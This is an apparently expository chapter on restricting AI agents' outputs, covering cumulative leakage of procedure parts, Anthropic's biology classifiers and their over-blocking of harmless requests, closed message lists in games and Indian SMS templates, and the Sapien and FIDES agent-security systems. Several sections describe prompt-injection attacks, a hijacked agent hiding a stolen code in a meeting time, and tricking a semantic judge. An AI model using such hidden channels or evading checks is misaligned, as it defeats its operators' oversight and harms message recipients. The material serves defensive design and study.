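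In one of these states, the agent has sent all ten parts and broken the rule. The other 1,023 states form the winning region. The shield permits every message until the reader has nine parts, and then blocks only the missing part.

A counter from 0 to 10 would need fewer states, but ten copies of part 1 would give the same count as the whole procedure. The number of states isn't a practical obstacle, because a program can store the state as a checklist with ten boxes. With forty parts, the automaton has over a trillion states, but the checklist needs only forty boxes. The classical method works if experts have listed the parts beforehand and something reliably recognises them.

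### What the reader already knows

The checklist starts empty, but the reader's knowledge may not. Suppose a shorter procedure has four parts, and the agent sends only part 3.

| Reader | Parts known before | Effect of receiving part 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | none | still lacks three parts |
| Keen amateur | 1, 2 and 4 | can now carry out the procedure |
| Expert | all four | none, since the expert could already do it |

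The same message is therefore harmless to the least and most knowledgeable readers but dangerous to someone in between. A designer who tests the shield only with laypeople and experts could miss the problem.

The reader's prior knowledge determines the automaton's starting state, and the shield usually cannot observe that knowledge. For every part, there could be a reader who lacks only that part. By Alglave and Cousot's theorem, a sound shield with no information about the reader must therefore block all ten parts of the longer procedure from the start. Such a shield needs no memory, but it also blocks every harmless use of those parts.

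An assumption about readers can relax this. If no reader knows more than three of the ten parts beforehand, the agent can safely send any six. A seventh might complete the procedure for someone who already knows the other three. But the assumed limit of three needs to be justified, and readers can learn more parts from other sources while the agent is writing to them.

Two employees who have each received a different five of the ten parts can also combine them. The shield could use one checklist for the whole company, but once nine people had each received a different part, it would refuse the tenth to everyone, even if those nine had never spoken to each other.

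*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that acceptable individual outputs do not guarantee a safe outcome for a user over time, and recommends that safety assessments track changes across interactions. But it also counts the growing collection and reuse of personal information among the harms that can accumulate. A shield that records for years what each person has learned would add to that collection.

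### Missile silos and the keystone principle

Officials who keep government secrets have faced this problem for decades. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, discusses a hypothetical case in which the location of one American missile silo is public but the locations of all 500 are secret. It is unclear whether a list of 23 silos, or one of 499, should be secret. A checklist could enforce any limit, but someone has to choose one.

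The chapter recommends avoiding such cases through the "keystone principle": officials who divide a secret into parts must withhold at least one key part. For the ten-part procedure, a shield might always block part 7 and permit the other nine. This needs no memory, and it works even if readers share information or already know a lot, provided nobody can get part 7 elsewhere. However, it also denies part 7 to everyone with a legitimate use for it.

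American policy has not always followed this advice. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an executive order that lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that the separate items do not. Guidance for some communications equipment went further and made any "substantially complete" list secret. According to the chapter, this leaves officials to decide whether 75% or 99% is substantially complete, which the guidance should have settled.

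### Recognising a part

The worked example also assumes that the labelling function recognises each part. An automaton can enforce a list of exact phrases, but an agent can express the same part of a procedure in many ways. One cake recipe might contain "bake at 180 °C for 40 minutes" and another "in a moderate oven until a skewer comes out clean". To give both the same letter, a person or model has to judge that they serve the same purpose. A message may also contain several parts, so the labelling function may have to choose among all 1,024 combinations. Or a message may contain only half a part, which the list does not provide for.

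Writing the list also requires semantic judgment, because somebody has to decide where one part ends and the next begins, and which facts are so widely known that blocking them is pointless. Nobody can write a complete list for open-ended knowledge, because there may be several routes to the same harmful result and researchers keep finding new ones. A shield that accurately tracks every part of the known route will still let through the parts of a route that its designers never considered.

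### Harmless answers that reveal a secret together

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured accumulation in an experiment about private information. They gave each of several agents one table of facts. In their main example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has a record of purchases, and a third has insurance claims. An attacker who asks all three can work out that a customer called John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for one, although no single table contains this.

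The experiment's 119 scenarios included both harmless and sensitive combinations of facts. The attacker was also a language model, and it received a correct plan for what to ask, so the results approximate a worst case. An attack succeeded if the attacker's final answer matched the hidden fact.

| Defence | Sensitive queries refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons before it answers | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
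| Each agent also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents pool their records and vote | 86–90% | 66–70% |

When the agents relied on reasoning alone, the attacker succeeded in over 60% of the sensitive cases. Having the agents estimate the questioner's knowledge and aims stopped most attacks, but it also made them refuse many useful requests. In the third defence, the agents shared their histories of queries and answers, and a single vote could block a query. This preserved more of the useful work.

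Even so, the agents with pooled records answered 10% to 14% of the sensitive queries. Patil and colleagues had told them in advance which combinations of facts were sensitive, an advantage that a shield for open-ended knowledge would not have. The models are from 2025, and Patil and colleagues suggest that more capable ones may be better both at recognising an attack and at completing harmless tasks.

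### A field that experts can map

A designer may not need to list all dangerous knowledge. In a narrow, well-studied field, experts can agree on what an agent must not pass on, and a classifier can look for that. Anthropic has tried something similar for biology, although biology is a very broad field.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier trained on written rules that separate permitted from restricted content. When the classifier detects restricted content, an older, less capable model answers instead. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions nevertheless stopped mid-task.

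At launch, Anthropic deliberately set the classifier to catch almost all questions about biology. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Over the following weeks, it took advice from internal and external experts, rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version switched to the older model about 85% less often for biology-related requests. This figure does not show how many of the remaining switches are for harmless requests, or how much harmful content the new version misses.

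Some of the remaining blocks are intentional. The classifier has a safety margin, so it also blocks requests that are very probably harmless. It restricts virology, toxicology and molecular design too, so Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology and drug development after the update. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a rule against helping with toxins would have obstructed that work.

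Anthropic accepts that some harmless requests will be blocked because a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That is a reasonable argument for a model that outperforms experts on some biological tasks, but a much weaker one for a pharmacy's agent, because patients need to know which drugs are dangerous together. More harmless requests may also be blocked as models improve. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, although its classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

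Anthropic is trying to verify the identity of professional researchers. Its *Expanding support for scientists* describes plans for an access programme with the US government, and according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is available only to vetted organisations. A verified virologist can then get an answer that an anonymous user cannot. Vetting gives the shield information that no message contains, but it does not reveal which parts of a procedure the virologist already knows or who they will share the answer with.

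## Closed sets of messages: a children's game and India's SMS templates

Anthropic's biology classifiers have to judge answers that nobody has read before. A designer can avoid this by restricting an agent to a fixed list of approved messages, which is one of the four ways out of the argument about shared metadata. Each approved message can have its own letter, and the labelling function only has to compare strings.

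Lists of approved messages are older than language agents. Disney used one to let children talk to strangers in an online game, and India's telecoms regulator imposes a looser version on more than two billion text messages a day. In both cases, people found ways to communicate things that nobody had approved.

### A sentence builder made of harmless words

In 1996 Disney was considering HercWorld, an online world for children based on its film *Hercules*, and asked the consultancy Electric Communities for advice. Randy Farmer, one of the firm's founders, tells the story in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown’s SpeedChat* (2007). Farmer asked what would make a message unacceptable. Disney answered that no child could be harassed, "even if they don't know they are being harassed". The consultants knew that text filters could not meet this standard, so they advised Disney to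 leave out chat.

Someone at the meeting suggested a sentence builder with a limited vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager replied that this would not work, because it had already failed in KA-Worlds, a project meant to connect sick children in different hospitals. The KA-Worlds developers spent several weeks on menus that offered only basic grammar and safe nouns, such as cars, animals and objects in the world. When they let a 14-year-old boy try it, he wrote within minutes, "I want to stick my long-necked Giraffe up your fluffy white bunny." The project then dropped the builder.

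The developers had checked every word in that sentence but not the sentence itself, and they could not have checked every possible sentence. If the builder had 12 menus, one for each word the boy used, with 50 choices in each, it could produce 50¹², or about 2.4 × 10²⁰, sentences. Someone reading one per second would need nearly eight trillion years. A finite vocabulary is therefore not much of a restriction, just as a keyboard's 95 characters can spell obscenities although no single character is obscene.

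### Complete sentences

Disney later tried a different approach in a small chat world for Zoog Disney, its television programming for pre-teens. Players chose from dozens of complete sentences. The experiment lasted about six months, and Farmer doubts it was ever very popular.

The idea returned a few years later in Toontown Online, a game for children aged seven and over. Its chat system, SpeedChat, lets a player pick a subject from a menu and then a sentence from a submenu. The game's designers report in *Building a Massively Multiplayer Game for the Million* (Mine, Shochet and Hughston, 2003) that they had feared players would find the menus too restrictive, but most of the feedback was positive. Children who typed badly did not have to worry about spelling, and ready-made phrases helped shy players start talking.

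SpeedChat also has slots. When a player selects "I need to find ...", the game uses its own records to fill the slot with the name of an item from one of the player's current tasks. The player cannot put anything else there.

A person can read a few hundred sentences and the names of all the items in a game. Disney's staff could therefore approve the actual texts that children would receive, whereas the developers of KA-Worlds had approved only the parts that made up messages.

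Toontown's designers were less strict about the names of players' characters. During testing they found that no automatic filter could reliably keep out offensive names. They built a name generator with several million possible combinations, such as "Good ol' Barney Fizzlehoffer". Probably nobody has read them all, so the designers presumably relied on checking the parts, as KA-Worlds had. That is safer for names than for sentences, because a name has no verb and leaves less room for innuendo. A player who wanted to invent a name had to get it past two filters and then a customer service representative, who made the final judgment about its meaning.

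### Spelling with furniture

Mine and colleagues wrote that players "cannot divulge personal information" through SpeedChat. Children who knew each other outside the game could type freely to each other through a second system, Secret Friends. One child first had to give the other a password, which worked once and expired after 48 hours. According to the designers, players could not exchange these passwords inside the game, so strangers could not use the system.

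Toontown then gave its players houses with movable furniture. As Habitat Chronicles describes it, one player would use SpeedChat to invite another home, arrange furniture in the shape of a number, and say "Okay". The visitor wrote the number down and answered "Okay". They repeated this until the visitor had the whole password, and then they could type anything to each other. Farmer learned of the trick from an acquaintance and does not say how common it was.

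Farmer had predicted something similar years earlier. The plans for HercWorld included puzzles in which children pushed columns and blocks around, and he objected that the children would arrange them into a swear word or a phone number.

Removing sentences from the list would not have solved this problem, since a message like "Okay" is already harmless. A sequence of harmless messages, combined with another visible action, conveyed the password. Sequences are much harder to review than individual sentences because there are so many of them. With 50 sentences, a player can send 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, different sequences of ten messages. Two players who agree that ten of these sentences stand for the ten digits can exchange a phone number without using furniture. But they first have to agree on the code, and the list has no sentence for doing that. Players who arrange chairs in the shape of a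 4 don't need a prior agreement, because others can recognize the digit.

An agent that can send only approved emails may still be able to choose details such as file names, meeting times or refund amounts. A hostile agent could send the stolen code 1607 to someone waiting for it outside the company by proposing a meeting at 16:07. To prevent this, a designer has to restrict those choices too. Hidden messages like this need a reader who knows to look for them, so they are a greater risk for leaked secrets than for threats, where the target usually has no reason to decode anything.

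### "Thanks" after a mistake

An approved phrase can also hurt a reader who hasn't agreed to any code. In the online card game Hearthstone, opponents cannot type to each other during a match. When the game came out in 2014, they could choose from six expressions: Thanks, Well Played, Greetings, Sorry, Oops and Threaten. In *Why Do Players Misuse Emotes in Hearthstone?*, Arjoranta and Siitonen analysed 76 discussions about bad manners on a large player forum, totalling about 332,000 words.

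They found that players could insult each other quite well with this vocabulary. "Thanks" is polite at the end of a good match but mocking just after the opponent has made a mistake. A greeting repeated during the opponent's turn means "hurry up". Players also insulted each other through how they played, for example by stalling or by playing all their other cards before the winning one. Players disagreed about what was rude. Some always said "Well played" after winning and meant it, while others took it as gloating.

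The developers changed the list but did not solve the problem. During early testing they removed a seventh expression, "Lucky", because players used it "for evil more than good". In 2016 they replaced "Sorry" with "Wow". Some players soon called "Wow" the best expression for bad manners, and players who accidentally kept an opponent waiting could no longer apologise.

Because Arjoranta and Siitonen searched for discussions of bad manners, their study shows how players insult each other but not how often. Evidence from Rocket League, a game of football played with cars, is even more informal. Epic Games' *How can I protect myself from online interactions in Rocket League?* recommends preset messages to players who want to limit contact with others. Rocket League's *We're Expanding Your Quick Chat Options* (2016) lists phrases including "Nice Shot!" and "What a Save!" A PC Gamer writer felt,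 in *Five annoying things that Rocket League players still do, years later*, that players used such phrases sarcastically about as often as sincerely.

Players of League of Legends can type freely rather than choose only from preset phrases, but they also suspect sarcasm in friendly messages. Poeller, Dechant and colleagues found this in *Suspecting Sarcasm* by showing positive or negative chat logs to 959 players.

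A closed list at least makes some of these insults easy to block. Rocket League's software detects when a team scores, so a shield could stop the scorers from sending "What a Save!" for the next five seconds. The shield would need only one letter for the phrase, one for the goal and a timer. It would also block a sincere compliment to a defender who nearly reached the ball. A similar rule for "Thanks" in Hearthstone would need a program that recognises mistakes, which is harder than detecting goals. Hearthstone lets players hide everything an opponent says, which avoids having to decide what the phrase meant.

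Sarcasm in a card game does little harm, but a fixed message can also be read as a threat. Suppose a landlord's agent has an approved message that reads "We hope you and your family are safe." Whoever approved it was probably thinking of storms, after which it would be a kind message. If the agent sends it during a rent dispute, an hour after someone has smashed the tenant's window, the tenant may well take it as a threat.

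### Registered templates in India

India uses a closed list on a far larger scale. Under 2018 regulations from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), companies that send commercial text messages have to register with the telecom operators. They register a sender name, called a header, and a template for each kind of message. The operators compare outgoing messages with the templates.

More than 300,000 senders have registered, according to the Ministry of Communications' *DOT and TRAI have taken widespread action for curbing spam calls* (2026). They sent 248 billion messages between April and June 2026, according to TRAI's *Quarterly Highlights of Action Against Unsolicited Commercial Communications (UCC)* (2026).

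When telecom operators first tried to enforce template matching, in March 2021, they blocked many harmless messages. Scroll.in's *OTPs delayed, Aadhaar authentication service crashes as telecom companies implement SMS regulation* reports that people struggled to receive the one-time passwords they needed for payments, and that the authentication service of Aadhaar, India's national identity system, crashed. Business Standard reported that banks and payment companies blamed the operators, who replied that companies and government bodies had failed to register their templates.

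Registration alone was not enough either. TRAI (2021) found that large banks, including the State Bank of India, were leaving out the identification numbers of templates they had already registered. These failures had nothing to do with what the messages meant. They may have happened only because the system was new, but they could still keep a patient from receiving a pharmacy's message.

The more persistent problem was the slots, which TRAI calls variables. A bank's template may have fixed wording but leave slots for an amount, a link or a phone number. TRAI (2025) says its investigations found that fraudsters routinely put malicious links, app downloads and callback numbers into the slots of approved templates. The operators did not know what each slot was for, so they could not check its contents.

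TRAI had tried to limit the slots in 2023. In February it told operators to allow only two per template, or three with recorded reasons. It also banned slots that directly follow one another or are separated only by a space, comma or other special character, since several short slots in a row amount to one long one. In May it permitted more than three slots in special circumstances, if the sender declared the purpose of each in advance. It also required operators to accept links and callback numbers only from a whitelist. But in November 2025 TRAI observed that the operators had still not implemented either the February or the May direction.

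### What fits into a slot

On 18 November 2025 TRAI issued a new direction, *measures to curb misuse of Headers and Content Templates*, which requires every slot to have a tag showing what it may contain. A numeric slot accepts only digits. Links, app downloads and callback numbers must match registered entries. An email slot accepts anything formatted as an email address. An alphanumeric slot, intended for content such as booking references, accepts up to 40 letters and digits in total.

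During the first 60 days of checking, operators could deliver messages that failed if they logged the fault. After that, they had to reject them.

The number of possible fillings shows how much of the message remains open. The table also gives this number in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possible fillings.

| Slot | Check | Possible fillings | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphanumeric | letters and digits, at most 40 characters | about 5 × 10⁷¹ | 238 |
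| Numeric, with ten digits | digits only | 10¹⁰ | 33 |
| Link, with 50 on the whitelist | must match a registered link | 50 | 5.6 |

The first figure comes from 26 capital letters, 26 small letters and 10 digits, which give 62⁴⁰ full-length strings. Shorter strings add less than 2%. The direction also mentions special characters but doesn't make clear which ones operators should accept. If they accept every character on a basic English keyboard, the slot can hold 95⁴⁰ different full-length strings, or 263 bits.

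That is enough room for a threat. Without its spaces, "I know where your daughter goes to school" is 34 letters long and fits into an alphanumeric slot, so a message could read "Booking ID: IknowWhereYourDaughterGoesToSchool". The rest of the message matches the template, and the threat would pass a check of characters and length.

A ten-digit numeric slot is much smaller, but it can hold an Indian mobile number. The whitelist for callback numbers does not apply to this slot because it has a different tag. So a fraudster could put a phone number where a template expects a reference number, if the surrounding words make a reader likely to call it. The email slot has a similar weakness, since a fraudster's address can have a valid format and the direction does not require it to be on a whitelist.

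Whitelisted links are much more restrictive, since a reviewer can open all 50. But somebody may change the page behind a link after the review. The direction also covers "dynamic" links, and if operators check only the start of such a link, the rest is another slot.

A small slot is easier to review but not necessarily safe. Suppose the pharmacy registers the template "Take _ tablets every _ hours", with one digit from 1 to 9 in each slot. That allows only 81 messages, or 6.3 bits, but one of them is "Take 8 tablets every 1 hours". A pharmacist could review all 81 for each drug and rule out the dangerous ones, but the right dose also varies between patients. It would be safer for the shield to fill both slots from the patient's prescription, as Toontown fills in item names, and let the agent decide only whether to send the message.

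### Complaints in 2026

The direction gave operators ten days to start requiring tags on every new template, but Airtel, a large operator, did not require them on its platform until 15 January 2026, according to SMSGatewayHub's *TRAI Update 2026*. The same notice allowed 30 days before checking had to begin. After the 60 days of logging that followed, Airtel would have started rejecting faulty messages around mid-April.

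Complaints rose after that, though they should have fallen if the tags had a large effect on spam as a whole. TRAI recorded 1.085 million complaints about unwanted commercial calls and messages from April to June 2026, about 50% more than in the same months of 2025. The total for July to September was 1.529 million, according to Prokerala's *Govt takes action against over 1.24 lakh telecom resources in Q3* (2026), which is 37% more than a year earlier.

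These totals are a poor test of the tags because they include phone calls and do not separate fraud through template slots from other spam. More people may also be complaining because it has become easier, as about nine in ten complaints now come through TRAI's app. Slot fraud could have fallen without a visible change in the totals.

The complaints do show a different limit of the system, which is that a template rule cannot affect a message that never goes through the check. Monthly figures from the Ministry of Communications show that 84% of the 3.1 million complaints in 2025 were about unregistered senders. According to the ministry, most of these senders use ordinary ten-digit numbers and so bypass the registration platform. Similarly, a rule that allows an agent to send only approved emails would not affect messages sent from a webmail account that the agent opens in a web browser.

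India's regulator responded in February 2026 by ordering operators to also use AI to detect spam across their networks, the industry body DSCI reports. In September it wrote AI-based detection into its regulations and gave consumers a way to appeal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Rules, Brings AI-based Detection, Automated Calls Under Framework* (2026).

TRAI says these systems flag suspected spam from ordinary numbers by analysing calling patterns, so they may not read the messages at all. Between April and June they flagged 1.44 billion of 836 billion incoming text messages. The operators deliver flagged messages with a warning and let the recipient decide, so a false alarm does less harm than blocking the message would.

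### Agents for an airline, a car and a hospital

Neither Toontown nor India's template system involved a language model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of the rules for language-model agents ordinary code can enforce without relying on a model's judgment. It considers six kinds of check, which it calls symbolic guardrails, and illustrates them with an airline's agent.

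- API validation: before the agent cancels a ticket, check that the ticket belongs to the customer.
- Schema constraints: reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer.
- Temporal logic: block all other tools until the customer has logged in.
- Information flow: keep data about other passengers away from the agent.
- User confirmation: have the program, not the agent, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation.
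- Response templates: after a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of the agent's own words.

The response template applies SpeedChat's method to a single occasion. The schema constraint does not restrict free text, because it accepts any message to the customer.

Hong and colleagues took written rules for an airline's agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records, and judged for each rule whether any of the six checks could enforce it. They then ran the agents with and without the checks. The table shows their results with GPT-5.

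| Agent | Enforceable rules | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks in place, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the program rejected every tool call that would have broken one. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before, though the improvement for the airline was too small to distinguish from chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents can use the error message from a rejected call to see what went wrong and try something else.

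So strict rules don't have to make an agent less useful, but most of these rules restrict tool calls rather than what the agent writes. API validation alone could enforce 81% of the enforceable rules for the airline, 65% for the car and 47% for the medical records.

The remaining 33 rules fall into four groups, and most of them concern the conversation itself. The first group sets a tone, for example by requiring a medical assistant to remain neutral. The second forbids invented information, so the airline's agent may tell customers only what they or its tools have supplied. The third prescribes the order of a conversation, for example by requiring the agent to ask about the customer before the trip. The fourth depends on common sense. For example, the airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and applying that rule requires judging what counts as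 asking.

Hong and colleagues point out that a designer can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. The airline could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This is easy to enforce, but most customers who want compensation will phrase it differently. It also blocks only the payment, so the agent could still promise compensation in writing, which can be expensive. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

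If an agent could send only templates, several of the 33 rules would become enforceable. The company would set the tone when it wrote the templates, and the agent could not invent a fact in a message with no slots. However, the agent would struggle with the open-ended conversations in these tests.

The sample is small and favourable to symbolic checks. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security, and only seven had rules precise enough to verify. The airline and car rules come from two of those seven. The medical test had no such rules, so language models wrote them using an automated hazard analysis. The overall share of enforceable rules, 93 of 126 (74%), is not an estimate for agents in general. Most of the 80 tests had no safety rules for the agent, and others had instructions such as refusing "anything unsafe", which no program can enforce as written.

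The classification was also the researchers' own judgment. They regard the share as a lower bound because they may have missed useful checks. However, they did not build checks for ten of the enforceable medical rules because doing so required expert knowledge, such as the appropriate dosage units for each drug.

### Who reads the templates

A closed set still requires semantic judgment, but it happens earlier, when someone reads a sentence and decides that it may go on the list. In Toontown, Disney's staff made that decision. In India, an operator must approve each template, which also belongs to a category, such as promotional or transactional.

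Between April and June 2026, operators blocked 7.3 billion promotional messages to people who had opted out of them. A program can do this without reading the text, by comparing the template's category with the recipient's preferences. But somebody first had to decide that the template was an advertisement, and senders have an obvious reason to want it classified as something else.

Judging messages in advance has advantages. The reviewer can spend an hour on a sentence, ask a lawyer, and consider how an anxious reader might take it, whereas a classifier must assess each message just before it is sent. One decision can also cover many messages. India's registered senders averaged roughly 800,000 messages each in that quarter. An error in a template spreads just as widely, but it is easier to find and correct than a classifier's scattered errors.

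Approving the wording is not enough, because the agent still chooses when to send it. A pharmacy or clinic can reasonably include "Your test results are normal" on its list, but it is dangerous to send that sentence to a patient whose results are not normal. The reviewer should therefore approve each sentence together with a condition that a program can check, in this case that the laboratory's record shows "normal" for this patient. The shield is then sound as long as the record is correct and the reviewer has not overlooked a situation in which the sentence does harm.

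But an agent restricted to approved messages can answer only questions that somebody anticipated. Suppose the pharmacy approves 40 messages, which cover 80% of the 200 questions it receives each day. One of the remaining 40 questions is whether it is safe to drink grapefruit juice with a new medicine. No approved message fits, so the agent replies that a pharmacist will call. This is safe if the patient can wait, but the pharmacist now has 40 calls to make, and answering unexpected questions is much of the reason to use a language model. The pharmacist can shorten the queue by writing a template about grapefruit juice, but only after working out which of the pharmacy's medicines it would be true for.

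## Rules on recipients: two systems for office agents

Approved templates limit what an agent can write. A designer who needs free text can instead limit who receives it and which data the agent may use. This works for harms that a system can identify from metadata alone, such as a patient's record reaching a stranger.

Two systems from 2026 apply rules of this kind to office agents. Google's Sapien derives the rules from each task a user sets, and Atlassian's Sentinel relies on a company's records about its documents and contacts. Both can stop many harmful actions without analyzing what a message means. But most attacks that get past Sapien use the content of a message or file that the task allows the agent to write.

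### A new policy for each task

A general office assistant needs different permissions for different tasks. If a user asks it to refund the person who sent money last week, the assistant needs a payment tool. If the user only wants a summary of the inbox, any payment is unauthorized. A permanent rule would have to allow payments in both cases or forbid them in both.

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposes that a language model write a new policy for each task and that ordinary code enforce it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to rules that depend on what the agent has already done and read.

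The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It does not receive emails, files or web pages, because an attacker could hide instructions for the agent in them (a prompt injection). An attacker who takes over the agent this way still cannot rewrite the policy, although the policy may be wrong if the model misunderstood the request.

A policy lists the permitted sequences of tool calls and sets conditions on their arguments. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must list the invoices first. It may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears on the list. ContrAgent checks similar conditions on tool calls, but Sapien uses new ones for each task, so every task has its own alphabet.

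Sapien turns the policy into an automaton that also stores the results of earlier calls. Suppose the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme to the accounts department and answer a question from Bob. It searches the inbox once for each job. The policy does not fix the search terms, so the automaton keeps both ways of matching the two searches to the two jobs. When the agent forwards message 9, the message counts as an Acme invoice under only one of these matchings, so the automaton drops the other. If it counted as one under neither, Sapien would block the call.

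The water tank shield looks ahead by solving a game, but Sapien only checks that the calls so far could begin a permitted sequence. Sapien can stop a forbidden call, but it does not guarantee that the agent can finish the task.

Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list", depend on details in another document. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the list. In this case the model that writes policies does read outside text, so anyone who can edit the list can give the agent new permissions.

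### One email to Alice

Suppose the user asks, "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice." The policy lets the agent read notes.md and then send one email to alice@corp.com. Code checks the file name, the address and the number of emails. If a hijacked agent tries to send the notes to a competitor, or to send Alice a second email, Sapien refuses the call.

Code cannot check whether the email is a faithful summary, so Sapien's policies can include semantic predicates, which are conditions that a language model evaluates. The policy contains a yes-or-no question, which Sapien gives to the model along with the notes and the proposed email. The answer splits the letter "email to Alice after reading the notes" into two, one for faithful summaries and one for unfaithful ones, so the model does part of the labelling.

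For each of these questions, Sapien gives the judging model only the two texts it has to compare, not the full record of the agent's work, so an attacker has fewer places to hide an instruction. But an attacker who wrote part of notes.md can still put an instruction in front of the judge. Suppose the notes report that a product launch has moved from May to July, and a hijacked agent tries to tell Alice that it is still in May. If the notes also contain a sentence that tricks the judge into answering yes, Alice receives the wrong date.

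The attacker still cannot send the email to anyone else, because a semantic predicate can only add to the restrictions that code enforces. A fallible judge is therefore safer here than it would be if it decided everything. But the judge is Alice's only protection against a false or threatening email.

### Attacks with every judge fooled

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two sets of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks in more realistic settings, with tools for services such as GitHub and Google Workspace.

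Researchers often test a defence by planting prompt injections and counting how often the agent obeys, but the result depends partly on how well the model itself resists. To avoid this, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every semantic predicate gave the answer the attacker wanted, and that a gap in a policy permitted everything if Sapien filled it from text the attacker could influence. The results therefore show how much the rules protect without any help from the semantic predicates.

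For comparison, they used allowlists, which name the tools that the agent may use for a task but place no conditions on their arguments.

| | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 949 | 212 |
| Blocked by an allowlist | 82.7–86.8% | 32.4% |
| Blocked by Sapien | 93.2–95.2% | 64.6% |
| Sapien's failures that depend on meaning | 82.1% | 84% |
| Sapien's failures from a loosely written policy | 1.8% | 16% |
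| Sapien's failures from unrestricted reading | 16.1% | none reported |

The ranges for AgentDojo cover four models, but the blocking rates for Toolathlon come from Gemini 3.8 Flash alone. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks with all four models, Sapien blocked between 62.5% and 85.0% of attacks.

Much of the difference between the two test sets comes from their attacks. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that has nothing to do with the user's task, so even an allowlist stops most of them. Toolathlon came without attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote attack goals that target the tools and data each task needs. These attacks are harder to block and probably closer to what a careful attacker would try.

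The rules made the agents only slightly less useful. Depending on the model, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy. Some of the failures came from conditions that were too literal. For example, one policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". The agents were also slower, averaging 679 seconds per Toolathlon task, compared with 548 without a policy.

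### A rejection turned into "strong hire"

On each test set, more than four in five of Sapien's failures depended on meaning. In most of these, the harm was in text the agent wrote, such as a file, the body of a message or the final answer to the user. In the others, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document that an attacker could change.

In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file called interview_summary.md, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire". In another, the agent writes walking directions across a campus, and the attacker wants the route to pass through dangerous construction zones. Tiffany and colleagues give these goals as examples and do not report whether either attack succeeded. A rule about tools and file names cannot stop either attack, because the honest and dishonest versions go into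 the same file.

An email has the same weakness. If the user asks the agent to send the interview summary to the head of recruitment, the agent can send a false summary and still get the recipient, the source and the number of messages right.

These failures show that once code has fixed the tools, recipients and sources, only a semantic judgment can stop most of the remaining attacks. They do not show how often that judgment would be wrong, because the analysis assumes it always is. A competent judge that compares the summary with the interview feedback might well notice the change to "strong hire".

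Even a perfect judge could not stop every attack, because an agent's final answer to its user is not a tool call and so never passes through Sapien. One AgentDojo goal, which asks the agent only to output a certain sentence, accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that test set.

The other failures have little to do with meaning. Some policies restricted which folder a new file could go in but not the file's name, so an attacker could change other files in that folder. Others let the agent open any web page, so an attacker could succeed if the goal was to make the agent visit a particular address.

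### Labels that travel with the data

Sapien's rules are based on the task, but rules can also be based on the data. FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, records who may read each document and applies the same limits to everything the agent writes from it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a sales report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a budget. If the agent has read both documents, FIDES treats whatever the agent writes next as based on both, so only Ben and Carla may receive it. FIDES finds these recipients by taking the names that appear on both documents' reader lists, without interpreting the documents or the agent's text.

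A second label records whether data comes from a trusted source. FIDES stores untrusted text, such as an email from outside the company, in a variable that the planning model cannot read. If the user wants a summary, a separate model without tools writes it into another variable, and the planning model passes it on unread. The text of an outside email therefore cannot influence who receives the summary.

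An outside email can influence the summary itself. Costa and colleagues point out that one of the emails could contain an instruction to produce an empty summary. A stricter rule could require the message to come from trusted data too, but then the agent could no longer send anyone a summary of outside email.

This limit also affects how Costa and colleagues count successful attacks. With FIDES's rules switched on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successful attacks, but they checked all three by hand and reclassified them as failures. Across the systems they tested, one reason for such corrections was that an attack had only changed a text, without changing the agent's plan or leaking confidential data. This definition of success is sensible for a system that controls the flow of data, but under it an attack that changed "reject" to "strong hire" in a summary might not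 count as a success either.

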